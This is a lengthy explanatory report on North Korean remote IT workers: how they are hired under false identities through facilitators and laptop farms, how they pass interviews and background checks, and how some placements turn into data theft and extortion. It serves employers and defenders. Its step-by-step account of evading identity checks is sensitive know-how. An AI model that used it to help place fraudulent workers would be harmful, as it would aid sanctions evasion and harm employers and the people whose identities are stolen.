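# North Korean remote IT workers mistaken for ordinary employee fraud or extortion

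## Who the workers are and whom they work for

A North Korean IT worker works remotely for a foreign employer under a false identity, at the direction of the North Korean state (officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK). The work is mostly ordinary, such as building websites, mobile apps and blockchain software, and occasionally animation. The employer thinks it has hired a developer in Texas, Ukraine or Singapore. The pay passes through other people's accounts to a team manager, then to a ministry or party office in Pyongyang. Several of those offices also build or sell weapons. Eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, outlined this arrangement in the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) and warned that the workers also steal data and cryptocurrency.

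Most of the public detail about the programme comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which eleven governments set up in October 2024 after the UN panel of experts on North Korea closed. The fullest account, *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (MSMT, 2025), draws partly on security companies such as Mandiant and DTEX. It attributes much of the rest only to an unnamed "MSMT Participating State", so outsiders cannot check that material.

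### From overseas delegations to remote work

Kim Jong Un, who took power in 2011, made information technology a national priority. State companies were sending programmers abroad by then or soon after, and one of them, Ryugyong Technology Company, has operated in China since at least 2012. In early 2015 the government reorganised the Korea Computer Center and moved much of it into a new body, the 313 General Bureau. The bureau answers to the Munitions Industry Department, which plays a central part in the ballistic missile programme, and according to MSMT it still runs more IT worker companies than any other body. Developers from one front company, Chonsurim, freelanced for a US maker of customer-management software for eight years, until November 2024.

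In 2017 the UN Security Council barred member states from giving North Koreans work permits and gave them until December 2019 to send home any who were earning income. The deadline reduced the number of host countries. During the pandemic, North Korea called many workers back, and employers in rich countries grew used to hiring people they had never met. A programmer in Sinuiju, on the Chinese border, needs no visa to work remotely for a company in Ohio. The state has been building up sites in Sinuiju, Rason and Pyongyang, with extra internet capacity from Chinese and Russian telecoms companies.

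MSMT found that workers in North Korea may earn about as much as their colleagues abroad but rely more on facilitators, the people outside the country who lend identities, host laptops or move money. As US authorities cracked down, the workers turned increasingly to Europe, where Mandiant saw them target companies in Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom. In late 2024, one worker was using at least twelve personas (false or borrowed identities) across Europe and the United States.

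### Who directs them

North Korean ministries, military bureaus and party offices each run their own teams of IT workers, usually behind a front company. Nearly all of these parent bodies are on the UN sanctions list. The table shows some of the teams that MSMT traced.

| Parent body | What else it does | IT worker company | Where the team works or has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions Industry Department | Ballistic missiles, oversight of the nuclear programme | Ryugyong Technology Company | China, Russia |
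| Ministry of Atomic Energy and Industry | Runs the nuclear weapons programme day to day | Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation | Shenyang and Dandong, China |
| Ministry of National Defense | Sells conventional weapons through its Bureau 53 | Chonsurim; Chinyong | Laos; Russia, Laos and China |
| Second Academy of Natural Sciences | Develops missiles and probably nuclear weapons | Sangsin | Laos |
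| Office 39 of the Workers' Party | Raises and manages money for the leadership | Kyonghung | Dandong, China |

The fifteen members of the Kyonghung team, for example, share the dormitory of a clothing factory near Dandong and work in groups of four, building gambling websites for about $5,000 each plus a monthly maintenance fee. They pose as Chinese freelancers by pasting their own portraits onto identity cards they found online. Every team has a manager, who must supply the documents and payment accounts and make sure each worker brings in at least $10,000 a month. The Ministry of State Security monitors some teams abroad to keep workers ideologically loyal and deter defection.

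### How many, and how much money

The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment*, an October 2026 notice to employers, refers to "thousands" of state-controlled workers and dozens of teams hiring facilitators, but gives no closer count. MSMT put the number at 1,000 to 2,000 workers outside North Korea in early 2025, plus 450 to 1,200 inside. Most of those abroad were in China (1,000 to 1,500), followed by Russia (150 to 300) and Laos (20 to 40). There were handfuls in Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Nigeria and Tanzania, and an unknown number in Cambodia. Russia was expecting 350 to 1,800 more during 2025, many of them on student visas.

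Older estimates are higher. In 2023 the UN panel estimated that 3,000 to 10,000 workers were abroad, and one government's figure for 2021 was 3,000 abroad and 1,000 at home. Part of the difference may reflect a real decline, since workers did go home, but MSMT calls its count conservative and sees the range of estimates as a sign of how hard the workers are to count.

The most widely used estimate of the schemes' income is the US Treasury's. *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, which announced sanctions on six people and two companies in March 2026, put the schemes' revenue at "nearly $800 million in 2024". MSMT's estimate for the same year is $350 million to $800 million, which places the Treasury's figure at the top of the range. MSMT's other figures give some reason for caution about that upper end. It puts average earnings at about $10,000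 a month, so even 3,200 workers, the sum of its two upper counts, would bring in $384 million a year. Reaching $800 million would take more workers than MSMT counted, or many high earners. The best can make $100,000 in a month, but nobody has published how many high earners there are.

MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) gives a similar-looking range of $450 million to $800 million for 2025, but this is the income from North Korean labourers abroad in general, not IT workers specifically. It covers between 35,600 and 101,280 people, some of them in Russian drone factories. A labourer in Russia earns about $7,500 a year. An average IT worker earns more than that within a month, which partly explains why so many state bodies want a team of IT workers.

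The workers keep little of what they earn. The FBI estimates that the state receives 85 to 90% of the revenue. According to MSMT, half of a worker's income goes to the parent organisation, at least another 5 to 10% goes to the government, and partners and superiors take further cuts, so the worker may keep as little as 5 to 10%. Some workers also have to pay in their own money. DTEX traced $1.97 million in payments between December 2025 and February 2026 through Korea Ryonbong General Corporation, a sanctioned defence company, according to SC Media's *North Korea’s IT worker scheme funds Russia’s war effort, report finds* (2026). DTEX found that the money supported domestic programmes as well as arms.

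### Salaried workers and cryptocurrency thieves

News coverage often confuses the IT workers with the North Korean hackers who rob cryptocurrency companies. Both lie about who they are, but the worker poses as an applicant to get a job and draw the pay, while the hacker typically poses as a recruiter, investor or old acquaintance to get the target to run malicious software. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes one such scheme, in which hackers invite people to a fake video meeting, play recorded webcam footage of someone the target knows, pretend the audio is broken and offer a "fix" that infects the computer. They took more than $400 million this way in eighteen months.

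North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts bring in much more money than its IT workers' wages, but less steadily. The country stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to the State Department figure in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). A single theft, from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, brought in $1.4 billion. The most capable hacking units belong to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the main foreign intelligence service, whereas the IT teams are spread across the government.

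The IT workers and the hackers do overlap, though. According to MSMT, the 722 Liaison Office, part of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, does both freelance IT work and hacking. An IT worker manager named Sin Chong Min developed a fake cryptocurrency game to steal credentials, and a hacking group that Microsoft calls Moonstone Sleet was promoting a game of the same name in the same months. An animation studio staffed by IT workers used many of the same facilitators as the hackers.

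Workers have also stolen on their own account. In March 2024 a developer working on the blockchain game Munchables, probably a North Korean IT worker, took about $62.5 million in cryptocurrency. Transfer services capped how much the thieves could move, and they cashed out only $6,220 before returning the money the next day.

Analysts disagree about how to read such cases. *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), published by the North Korea specialists 38 North, objects that MSMT treats the workers as a branch of the hacking programme and so blurs "two related but sometimes distinct ecosystems". Its main example is Munchables, where the culprits knew how to write the game's code but had little idea how to launder money, which is roughly what one would expect of programmers who saw an opening. It also points out that MSMT reports collaboration between the workers and the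 hackers without explaining whether it is routine or improvised. The difference matters to employers because routine collaboration would make every placed worker a possible way in for the hackers, while occasional collaboration would mean that most placements are about wages. The public evidence indicates that the two groups sometimes collaborate, but not how often.

### Why a good employee can still be an insider

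An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, including contractors and people hired under false names, however well they behave. Between July and December 2022, a US start-up employed several Chonsurim workers. One held a senior post that let him assign work worth up to $250,000, and he subcontracted to other North Koreans. A company may be quite satisfied with what such workers produce. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by the lawyers Welling, Shaheen and colleagues (2026), describes how the workers perform their assigned duties while their salaries go to the North Korean government, and how their legitimate credentials let them steal data, leave a hidden way back in or, in some cases, extort the employer later.

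Someone the employer has never heard of would decide whether a worker does more than collect wages, but some harm occurs even without that decision. The FBI reports that most of the workers are under orders to record their screens to document their day's work, so data "almost always" leaves the company even when nobody set out to steal it. The recording is stored on the worker's own machine, which may be several connections away from the company laptop. The wages can also be put to harmful use. Ryugyong, the front company in the table that had at least eight employers in five countries on its books in 2025, was also trying to buy drone parts, and its staff had diagrams of missile guidance circuits.

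All this assumes that somebody knows the worker is North Korean. Establishing that requires attribution, a judgement about who was behind an act, made with a stated level of confidence. The employer has little evidence for making one. North Korean teams now pay freelancers in Pakistan, India, Nigeria and neighbouring countries to sit interviews or do the daily work, and the FBI acknowledges that victims may find it hard to recognise North Korean involvement.

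On 4 August 2026, four days after the eleven governments issued their alert, North Korea's foreign ministry rejected it. *한미일 등 ‘北 IT인력 공동대응’에…北 “무근거한 중상모략* (조, 2026), a report in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo, quotes the ministry calling the accusation "groundless slander". *DPRK blasts US-led cyber threat warning* (RTHK, 2026) reports that a spokesperson also called it "illogical" for the country with the world's biggest cyber force to complain of cyber threats from others. The remarks RTHK carried were about American motives and military exercises and did not address any of the alert's details.

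Some of the evidence came from outside the accusing governments, all of which are opposed to Pyongyang. Analysts at 38 North found animation work for foreign studios on a misconfigured North Korean server, and DTEX's tracing of the money agrees with leaked chat logs and transactions from a North Korean payment server. Against this evidence, North Korea's denial is weak, at least on whether the programme exists. It is stronger in individual cases, where the evidence is often thinner.

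Misclassification means recording a state-directed case as ordinary misconduct or crime, or the reverse, because someone judged the case wrongly or nobody judged it at all. The reverse error has victims too, and the FBI warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of catching legitimate employees and qualified applicants. How worried to be about either error depends partly on the base rate, which is how often something happens in a defined group over a defined period, before anyone looks at the facts of a particular case. Calculating a base rate from "thousands of workers" would also require the number of remote hires or applications among which those workers are found, and that will differ between a bank and a small cryptocurrency start-up.

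A company that dismisses a North Korean developer for moonlighting, believing it is ordinary misconduct, stops paying the salary but may not think to ask where the screen recordings went, whether the colleague who vouched for the developer is real, or whether it has been paying a sanctioned government. It can face penalties under US law for such payments even if it didn't know about them. The case also never gets counted as one involving a North Korean worker, so the next employer who uses those counts to judge how likely such a hire is will underestimate the risk.

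## How a false identity gets hired and stays employed

An employer who dismisses a North Korean developer for moonlighting has usually hired that developer through an ordinary process, with a résumé, video calls, a background check and a laptop sent by courier. The background check tests whether a name has a clean record, the interview tests whether somebody can answer questions, and the delivery tests whether somebody is at an address. The scheme works largely because a different person can pass each test, and employers don't always check that the same person passed them all.

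### Three views from the inside

In June 2025 someone applied to be an AI architect at Nisos, a US company that investigates job candidates and employees for its clients. Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* recounts that the résumé repeated the job advertisement word for word and claimed the candidate had used tools before they existed. An interviewer asked how "Hurricane George" had affected the candidate's home in Florida. The storm was in 1998, but the candidate calmly reported minor rain and wind. Nisos played along and shipped a specially configured laptop, and its camera showed a closet full of other machines.

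For several months, the worker then unknowingly provided information about a team of 22, whose operation Nisos describes in *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation*. Nisos attributes the team to North Korea with high confidence. It is less sure where the members were, and places some of them at Mount Tarak in North Korea because at least three mentioned "Tarak" in their chats.

This account comes mostly from Nisos, which sells this kind of investigation. The company told NBC News that it had coordinated with the FBI before mailing the laptop, but the FBI would neither confirm nor deny any specific investigation. Nisos's report that 0.35% of applications led to an offer also looks wrong, because its own totals, 76 offers from 166,893 applications, give about 0.05%. The 0.35% figure matches the share of interviews that led to an offer.

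*Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2*, published in August 2026, describes how two security researchers, Eldritch and García, invented a cryptocurrency start-up called Ballena Azul, hired three suspected North Korean developers and gave them virtual desktops that recorded nearly every click. The recruiter who supplied them thought García was his accomplice inside the company, so the developers never had to get past anyone trying to keep them out. The researchers also cut the network and made the mouse cursor vanish at random, which makes the developers' poor output hard to judge.

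The third account, *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026), is by an independent researcher who talked their way into two of one cell's Slack workspaces and followed a new recruit called Jasmine through her first three weeks. McKenzie did not hack into any systems, and withheld some identifying details for privacy, so readers cannot check those details. A list the cell shared with its American partner places nine active members in the Chinese cities of Shenyang and Dalian. The list also presents the members as Chinese, Japanese and Russian, so the locations may not be reliable either.

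All three teams let a stranger in. More careful teams may work differently.

### Who does what

The cell that McKenzie watched splits its members into callers, who speak good English and attend interviews and client meetings, and developers, who do the technical work. Jasmine, a caller, had no technical skills and had never had a job interview, but within days of arriving she had a persona and an appointment with a client's chief executive. Colleagues who already had contracts with the same client did the technical work.

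Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* describes a team with an administrator, a manager and team leads. Below them, each worker ran one to four personas and was responsible for all of the personas' work, which the worker either did personally or passed to an outside freelancer, whom the team called a "bidder". A shared dashboard tracked everyone's performance.

Facilitators supply what the workers need in the country where they claim to live. In July 2025 the FBI said Americans had received laptops for the workers, opened financial accounts, helped pay for AI models and background-check services, attended online meetings and set up front companies. Only some knew what they were part of. According to the FBI's October 2026 notice, the workers look for facilitators on ordinary job boards, often posing as Chinese nationals who need a US presence or as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine.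 They seek out people in financial trouble who will not ask questions, and have threatened some with violence to make them continue.

Nisos found that the team it investigated recruited on Reddit, Discord and adult webcam sites, and offered some Americans half the salary. Other workers mainly want to use someone's name. Aidan Raney, who founded an investigations firm and dealt with the workers undercover, told Fortune (2025) that they wanted a persona "extremely close to my real-life identity" to get past background checks.

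Some front companies pose as staffing firms. McKenzie alleges that MageHire, a US agency offering AI and back-end engineers to start-ups, is one, and that its chief executive places the cell's workers under false names and covers for them when a placement fails. This is one researcher's reading of the cell's messages, not a court's finding. Such an arrangement would suit the scheme because clients tend to assume that the agency has checked the workers it places. The FBI regards contract work as a common way for these workers to get hired for the same reason.

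The person at the keyboard may not be North Korean. The FBI noted in October 2026 that the freelancers whom teams pay in South Asia and West Africa sometimes take over a whole job for a fraction of the salary. Others apply by hand for as many openings as they can in a set time. In *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits* (2026), the security company Flare describes documents it found about recruits from further afield. One recruiter told a candidate from a sanctioned country that the job meant working under someone else's identity and asked whether that was a problem. SC Media's *North Korea recruits Iranian workers for IT job fraud* reports that recruiters scouted Iranians on LinkedIn and coached them for interviews. An employer could therefore interview an American, receive code from a Pakistani freelancer and pay a team manager in China under one name.

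### Persona and application

The employer first receives a résumé and usually a LinkedIn profile. The name often belongs to a real person, so a search will turn up genuine records. Workers on the Nisos team bought identity details and accounts from brokers at $20 to $200 an item. McKenzie found a shared workbook with about 1,200 female identities in preparation, in which someone had filled in birthdays hundreds of rows ahead of the names. A separate sheet held the addresses, bank details and credit scores of three real American women. The BBC's *North Korea sent me abroad to be a secret IT worker* describes a defector it calls Jin-su, who used hundreds of false IDs over the years. Workers also pay to apply through a facilitator's networking account, which may have years of genuine activity.

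Recruiters check references to catch invented careers, but the personas on the team Nisos investigated vouched for one another. McKenzie's cell generated work histories with a standing AI prompt that excluded US companies, so a North American employer would struggle to verify them. The FBI advises confirming jobs and degrees directly with the businesses and universities, which at least avoids relying on the applicant's colleagues.

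Rejection does a team very little harm. About 13% of the Nisos team's applications led to an interview, and an employer who turned down a persona had no particular reason to tell the next employer.

Freelance platforms can notice patterns more easily than employers can. In the FBI's alert of 31 July 2026, the eleven governments ask platforms to look for several accounts that share one identity document, payment accounts in another name, users who stay logged in for unnaturally long periods, and false reviews that users write about themselves. An employer who hires through the platform sees one account and can spot few of these signs. The governments therefore ask platforms to examine documents more strictly, require in-person interviews and flag unusual changes automatically.

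### Interview

The person the employer interviews on video may be the worker, a caller or a paid American. The employer asks technical questions to test competence and uses the video to check that the candidate is real. The FBI suggests asking candidates to leave their background unobscured, show the view from the window and wave a hand in front of their face, which can disrupt AI-generated video.

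These tests can help detect a fake face, but an American facilitator in a real American house passes all of them. In the Nisos case, such facilitators sometimes attended interviews while a worker abroad supplied the technical answers. Even meeting in person is not conclusive. The eleven governments warn that workers increasingly use proxies to meet clients face to face and build trust before a contract.

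Some candidates do give themselves away. At Ballena Azul, a developer calling himself Jack Anderson kept glancing off-screen, apparently to read a live translation. When the tool seemed to fail during a later team meeting, he used a coughing fit to avoid speaking. The hurricane question worked for Nisos too. A nervous, honest applicant might also bluff about the weather, but this bluff was convincing evidence because the résumé was already suspicious.

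The July 2026 alert lists poor machine translation as a warning sign but cautions that language models can now produce convincing profiles and messages. Other signs include offers to work below the market rate, faces that do not match the photo ID, and a contact who seems to be a different person at different times of day. The FBI recommends keeping an image from the first interview and comparing it with later meetings, which is a more direct check because it tests whether the person who got the job is the one doing it.

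### Identity check

The employer then asks for a driving licence or passport, a Social Security number, and perhaps a drug test or a set of fingerprints. A background check on a stolen identity returns the victim's record, which may be clean. If the owner lends the identity willingly, there may be no forgery to detect. The cybersecurity news site The Record covered an indictment in which prosecutors alleged that a man let a worker apply for a job with his documents.

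The teams have adapted quickly to physical tests. In July 2025 the FBI recommended in-person drug tests or fingerprinting to confirm a candidate's identity and location. In October 2026 it warned that workers were paying Americans to provide the urine samples and fingerprints. Nisos found the team it investigated offering $300 for a drug test. Requiring a test still costs the team money and involves another accomplice who might talk, but a clean result shows only that someone took the test.

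Some forgeries are poor. One of the three developers at Ballena Azul said he lived in Pasadena, Texas, but sent a California licence and details of a New York bank account. Data embedded in the licence image showed that Google's Gemini had processed it. Another sent a New York licence in somebody else's name. Jack's documents were more consistent. He sent a licence from the Texas city where he said he lived and a valid Social Security number. Eldritch and García, playing a careless chief executive, accepted all three. An employer who compared the documents would probably have stopped two of them. A fourth candidate refused to show photo ID until at least a month into the job, after the first salary payment, and was not hired.

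The FBI recommends that US employers use E-Verify (the government's system for checking the right to work), or require a US passport, several forms of identification or a live identity check. It says only that these measures "raise friction". It also advises against relying on lists of names that North Korean workers have used, because the real owner of a stolen name may be looking for a job too.

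### Delivery of the laptop

The new employee supplies a delivery address, and the company laptop soon connects from a house in the right country, although the person using it is elsewhere. In a laptop farm, a facilitator keeps employers' laptops running at home or in an office so that workers abroad can operate them. Some facilitators install remote-desktop software. Others attach a KVM-over-IP device, which lets someone control a computer's keyboard, screen and mouse over the internet. The device works even before the operating system has started, and corporate security software has difficulty detecting it.

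The FBI advises employers to ship equipment only to the address on the employee's identity documents, to ask for more paperwork if the employee wants it sent elsewhere, and to give no access until the background check is complete. These steps would have caught the applicant at Nisos, whose delivery address matched neither the one on the résumé nor that of the real Floridian whose name was stolen. They would still miss a facilitator who lends both a name and a home address.

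The farms are also getting smaller. The FBI reported in October 2026 that teams now maintain more farms with fewer laptops in each, so that one raid or one nervous host does not end many jobs at once. The published cases fit this, but there are only a few. FBI agents found 90 laptops at the home of one facilitator, Christina Chapman, according to The Week's *The Hermit Kingdom's laptop warriors*. The closet that Nisos photographed in 2025 belonged to a farm of about 20. Tom's Hardware's *FBI shuts down over 40 North Korean laptop farms* reports just over 200 seized devices, or roughly five per farm if they came from all of them.

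Employers probably get fewer warnings when laptop farms are smaller. The Korea Daily's *Stolen IDs and laptop farms* describes an AI start-up that learned, a day after a new hire started, that the worker's internet address matched a known laptop farm in New Mexico. Such a match is possible only if someone has already identified the farm, which is less likely with five laptops in a spare bedroom than with ninety.

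### Daily work

From then on the employer receives code and messages, and someone attends meetings. A manager may not notice that the employee can't do the job, because managers mostly judge output and several people can contribute to it. Nisos saw three arrangements on the team it studied. An American might be the visible employee while a worker abroad did the job, and the two usually split the pay equally. A worker might do both parts, or might attend the meetings and pass the tasks to a freelancer. Using a freelancer lets one worker hold more jobs, but it may also expose the employer's code to someone the team barely knows.

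The quality of the work varies. At Ballena Azul, the developers looked up basic techniques, pasted a web address into a field meant for a cryptocurrency wallet and complained to ChatGPT when they couldn't obtain free test currency. Their employers were partly to blame because they were sabotaging the work. McKenzie describes a more worrying placement, in which two members of the cell bill for Okta and Auth0 work done for their client's customers. These products control who can log in to a company's systems. One of the two admitted internally that he had no Auth0 experience, but the client had apparently not found out, and the work gave him a role in other companies' security.

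Monitoring laptop activity is not enough to identify these workers, since some suspected workers have asked ChatGPT for scripts that keep a machine looking busy. The FBI recommends checking identity throughout employment, an approach it calls "identity in depth". The employer combines several signals, each of which may have an innocent explanation, before deciding whether an employee deserves closer scrutiny. This depends on departments sharing information. Human resources may know that the delivery address changed, IT that someone installed remote-access software, and the line manager that the employee's voice in meetings sounds different from the one at interview.

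### Payment

Payroll receives bank details, or sometimes a request to pay by money-transfer service or in cryptocurrency. Comparing the name on the account with the name on the contract may not expose a false identity, because the account may really belong to the facilitator whose name the worker is using, or a facilitator may have opened it for the persona. The eleven governments say that in many cases the account holder keeps a fee and sends the rest to a foreign account. When a staffing agency handles the pay, the client can learn even less because it sees only the agency's account.

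Banks close the teams' accounts when they look suspicious, so the workers have to keep asking payroll to change their bank details. The FBI recommends watching for employees who do this often and for separate employees whose banking information matches. One request means little, because plenty of honest people change banks. Several requests in a year from someone whose laptop also went to an unexpected address would be a better reason to look more closely.

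### What AI tools contribute

OpenAI (2025) reported in February that it had banned accounts whose users behaved like North Korean IT workers, and in June it described more bans. According to Axios' *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025), the banned users had asked ChatGPT for help at nearly every stage of the scheme: cover letters, answers to coding tests, help with video-spoofing tools, résumés produced in bulk to match job descriptions, and messages to recruit Americans as laptop hosts. OpenAI said in both reports that it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, so it based its attribution on their behaviour.

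Anthropic (2025) reported in August that North Korean operatives had used its model Claude to get and keep remote jobs at Fortune 500 technology companies. According to a trade-press summary, Expert Insights' *Anthropic*, they used it to build identities and portfolios, prepare for interviews, and automate tasks once hired.

Inside accounts show that ChatGPT supplied the university, home address and timed five-minute introduction for one of the personas in McKenzie's cell, and that workers on the Nisos team read AI-generated answers off their screens during interviews. The Asia Business Daily's *Using AI to Answer Interview Questions and Alter Faces*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that others have used AI to alter their faces. The Week adds that workers ask for help with Thanksgiving greetings and the rules of American football.

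AI probably helps people like Jasmine most. With a model's help, a caller can talk about software she has never written, and a developer with weak English can write like a native speaker. None of these companies has measured how many more jobs the teams get by using AI, and the scheme was flourishing before these tools existed. AI has not replaced the facilitators either. In October 2026, the FBI saw teams relying on them more, which would make sense if employers have started asking for things that software can't supply, such as a fingerprint or a physical address.

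A ban by one AI company may not stop a team for long. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that people who abuse the company's models, not only North Koreans, typically combine AI with older tools and may use different companies' models at different points in their work. Employers can't infer much from AI use alone, because honest applicants also ask chatbots to tailor their résumés.

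## From collecting a salary to stealing data and demanding ransom

A North Korean team usually gains more from keeping a job than from robbing the employer. Secureworks, a security company that had investigated several placements, concluded in October 2024 that the main aim was usually to draw a salary for as long as possible, CyberScoop reported. In some of these cases, though, the worker had moved on to data extortion, which means demanding payment not to publish or sell stolen data and doesn't have to involve locking any systems. Rafe Pilling of Secureworks said the workers now wanted "higher sums, more quickly", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Escalates Fake IT Worker Schemes to Extort Employers*.

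On 23 January 2025, the FBI followed with a formal warning to employers, *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025). It said that after companies discovered the workers on their networks, the workers had held stolen data and code hostage until the companies met ransom demands, and in some instances had published the code. The FBI called the extortion recent but did not explain it or give the number of victims or the sums involved. About login details, it said only that workers "could attempt" to collect credentials and session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in, to work from other machines.

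Officials had previously seen the workers mainly as helpers. Help Net Security's *North Korean IT workers are extorting employers, FBI warns* quotes earlier guidance, which said they might share access with North Korean hackers or help sell stolen data, but were "unlikely to be involved in malicious cyber activities themselves". By January 2025, the FBI was saying that the workers stole data themselves.

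*DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale* (Collier, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, also reported that the workers had made more extortion attempts since late October 2024 and had targeted larger organisations. Recently dismissed workers threatened to publish their former employers' data, including source code for internal projects, or give it to a competitor.

### Copying, theft and extortion

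Almost every placement involves some copying of data, if only through the screen recordings that the FBI says most workers must make. These recordings capture whatever was open that day, whether a routine web form or a customer's records.

Workers also copy whole repositories of company source code to their own GitHub profiles and personal cloud accounts. The FBI acknowledged in January 2025 that this is "not uncommon among software developers". Company code in a developer's personal account is therefore a security problem, but it is weak evidence of the developer's motives or nationality. A copied repository is more dangerous than a screen recording because it is complete and easy to publish.

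In deliberate theft, the worker takes something because it is valuable. The clearest examples are from cryptocurrency companies. US prosecutors allege, in charges reported by The Atlanta Voice, that Jong Pong Ju used his access to an employer's systems to steal about $175,000 in February 2022. A month later, they say, Kim Kwang Jin took about $740,000 by altering the code of two of his employer's smart contracts, programs that move cryptocurrency automatically. Neither man would have needed to demand a ransom, because he already had the money. The Justice Department says the conspiracy began around December 2020, more than a year before the first theft.

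North Korea may also want stolen information for its own use. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told Fox News in *North Korea’s fake IT worker scheme takes dangerous turn* (2026) that when workers get inside a "particularly juicy target", his company has seen them hand the operation to a team that uses malware. Meyers did not say whether those teams collected anything.

Extortion differs from drawing a salary or quietly stealing data because the worker has to tell the employer about the theft. That normally ends both, so a team has good reason to wait until it has lost the job anyway. An employer who has received no threat therefore can't assume that the worker took no data.

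### How often each happens

The FBI's statement that workers "almost always exfiltrate data" is a general judgement, and no published count supports it. Sources differ on how often workers steal data deliberately. The law firm WSGR told clients in May 2026 that the perpetrators steal data, source code and trade secrets "in many cases". The Justice Department, describing schemes that reached more than 100 US companies, said more narrowly that workers gained access to sensitive information and "in some cases stole" it, as quoted in HSToday's *DOJ Cracks Down on North Korean Cybercrime Scheme Targeting U.S. Companies*.

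Extortion seems to be less common than theft. WSGR reports it in "a smaller subset of cases". Sophos' *NICKEL TAPESTRY expands fraudulent worker operations* calls extortion a secondary source of revenue and mentions "several attempts" reported in 2024. In October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that workers extort businesses "for substantial payments", but the quoted remark includes no figure for the payments or the number of businesses (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

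No public source gives the share of placements that lead to extortion. Calculating it would require counting all demands, including those that victims paid quietly, and all placements, including those that nobody detected. The share would also depend heavily on which placements were counted. Because the demand usually comes when the job ends, the share must be higher among dismissed workers than among all workers. Law firms and security companies mostly hear about cases that have already gone wrong, so they probably overestimate the share for placements in general.

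### From access to demand

The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) of fourteen North Koreans, filed in St Louis on 11 December 2024, is the most detailed public account of how these demands unfold. It alleges that the defendants worked for two front companies, Yanbian Silverstar in China and Volasys Silverstar in Russia, which together employed at least 130 IT workers and called them "IT Warriors". Prosecutors also allege that the scheme brought in at least $88 million between April 2017 and March 2023, and that the workers sometimes extorted their employers. The defendants are presumed innocent.

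The $88 million covers the whole scheme, not only extortion. If 130 people had worked for the full six years, it would come to about $9,400 per person per month, close to the usual quota of $10,000. This estimate is rough because staff came and went, but wages alone could plausibly account for nearly all of the money.

Prosecutors describe seven placements at eight organisations (one was through a staffing company). Three ended in extortion.

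| Employer | The job | The demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-based nonprofit, Indiana | 15 days in June 2021 | Salary for the last pay period, on the day of dismissal | The worker posted source code online. The nonprofit paid $2,730 that day, and the worker took the code down |
| Software company, Oregon | Four months to February 2022, for about $59,000 | $10,000, 17 days after dismissal | The company refused. Two days after the demand, the worker published its data |
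| Talent-hiring firm, Texas | Eleven months to February 2023, for about $50,000 | About $2,200, in the weeks after dismissal | The firm refused. The worker published its data on the first day of the demands and kept asking for another 15 days |

All three workers began with the ordinary access that came with their jobs. They must then have copied the material, although prosecutors don't say when. Sophos reports that workers may take data within days of being hired and use it only after the job ends. The Indiana case fits that pattern, since the worker had code to publish after barely two weeks.

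Next, the employer ended the job. Prosecutors do not allege in any of the three cases that the employer had realised it was dealing with a North Korean, though the FBI's phrase "after being discovered" might suggest this. The Texas firm dismissed its employee after finding out that he was secretly outsourcing his work, and it demanded the names of the people he was using. By contrast, a children's mental health nonprofit in New York learned from the FBI that it had a North Korean on staff, after two and a half years and at least $158,000 in pay, but prosecutors describe no ransom demand there. A dismissal for an ordinary reason can evidently set off a demand, even if the employer hasn't identified the worker as North Korean.

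The demand may look like a pay dispute. The Indiana worker asked for salary he said he had earned, and WSGR describes workers who threaten leaks to force a "severance" payment. In the Indiana and Texas cases, the worker published data on the day he made his first demand, before he could have known whether the employer would pay. Workers can therefore publish data to pressure an employer into paying, as well as to punish one that refuses.

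Refusing to pay can be expensive. The Oregon company declined to pay $10,000, and publication then cost it "hundreds of thousands of dollars", a loss that the Justice Department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted* cites as proof that the threats were real. Paying provides little certainty, though. The Indiana nonprofit got its code taken off one website but could not know whether the worker had kept another copy. US sanctions law also generally prohibits such payments.

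More recent cases follow the same sequence. *North Korean scammers are getting hired, then holding companies to ransom* (Campbell, 2026) describes a large New Zealand business that hired a remote contractor who used forged papers and had a local accomplice run the laptop. Once exposed, the contractor threatened to release commercially sensitive information. The business ended the contract and refused to pay, according to New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre.

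An employer facing such a threat needs to know whether the worker has the data. This is harder to establish when staff connect to a virtual desktop from their own computers, which may lack the company's logging tools. Collier reported that by January 2025 North Korean workers were operating against employers with this set-up.

### Why the demands seemed to multiply

North Korean IT workers were demanding ransoms by June 2021, the date of the earliest of three demands in the St Louis indictment. That demand became public three and a half years after the nonprofit paid. All three were made before October 2024, when The Record's *The latest in North Korea’s fake IT worker scheme* quoted Secureworks as calling ransom demands "a tactic not observed in earlier schemes". Some of the apparent shift to extortion was therefore a delay in reporting.

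It's harder to explain the whole change this way. Google drew on several sources when it reported more extortion attempts and larger targets, but it published no counts. The sums also appear to have grown. The largest demand in the indictment was $10,000, whereas a contractor dismissed for poor performance in one of Secureworks' 2024 cases demanded hundreds of thousands of dollars in cryptocurrency. This comparison is imperfect, because a small nonprofit that settles for $2,730 is unlikely to hire a security company that will later write about the case. Extortion probably did increase in late 2024, but nobody has published data showing by how much.

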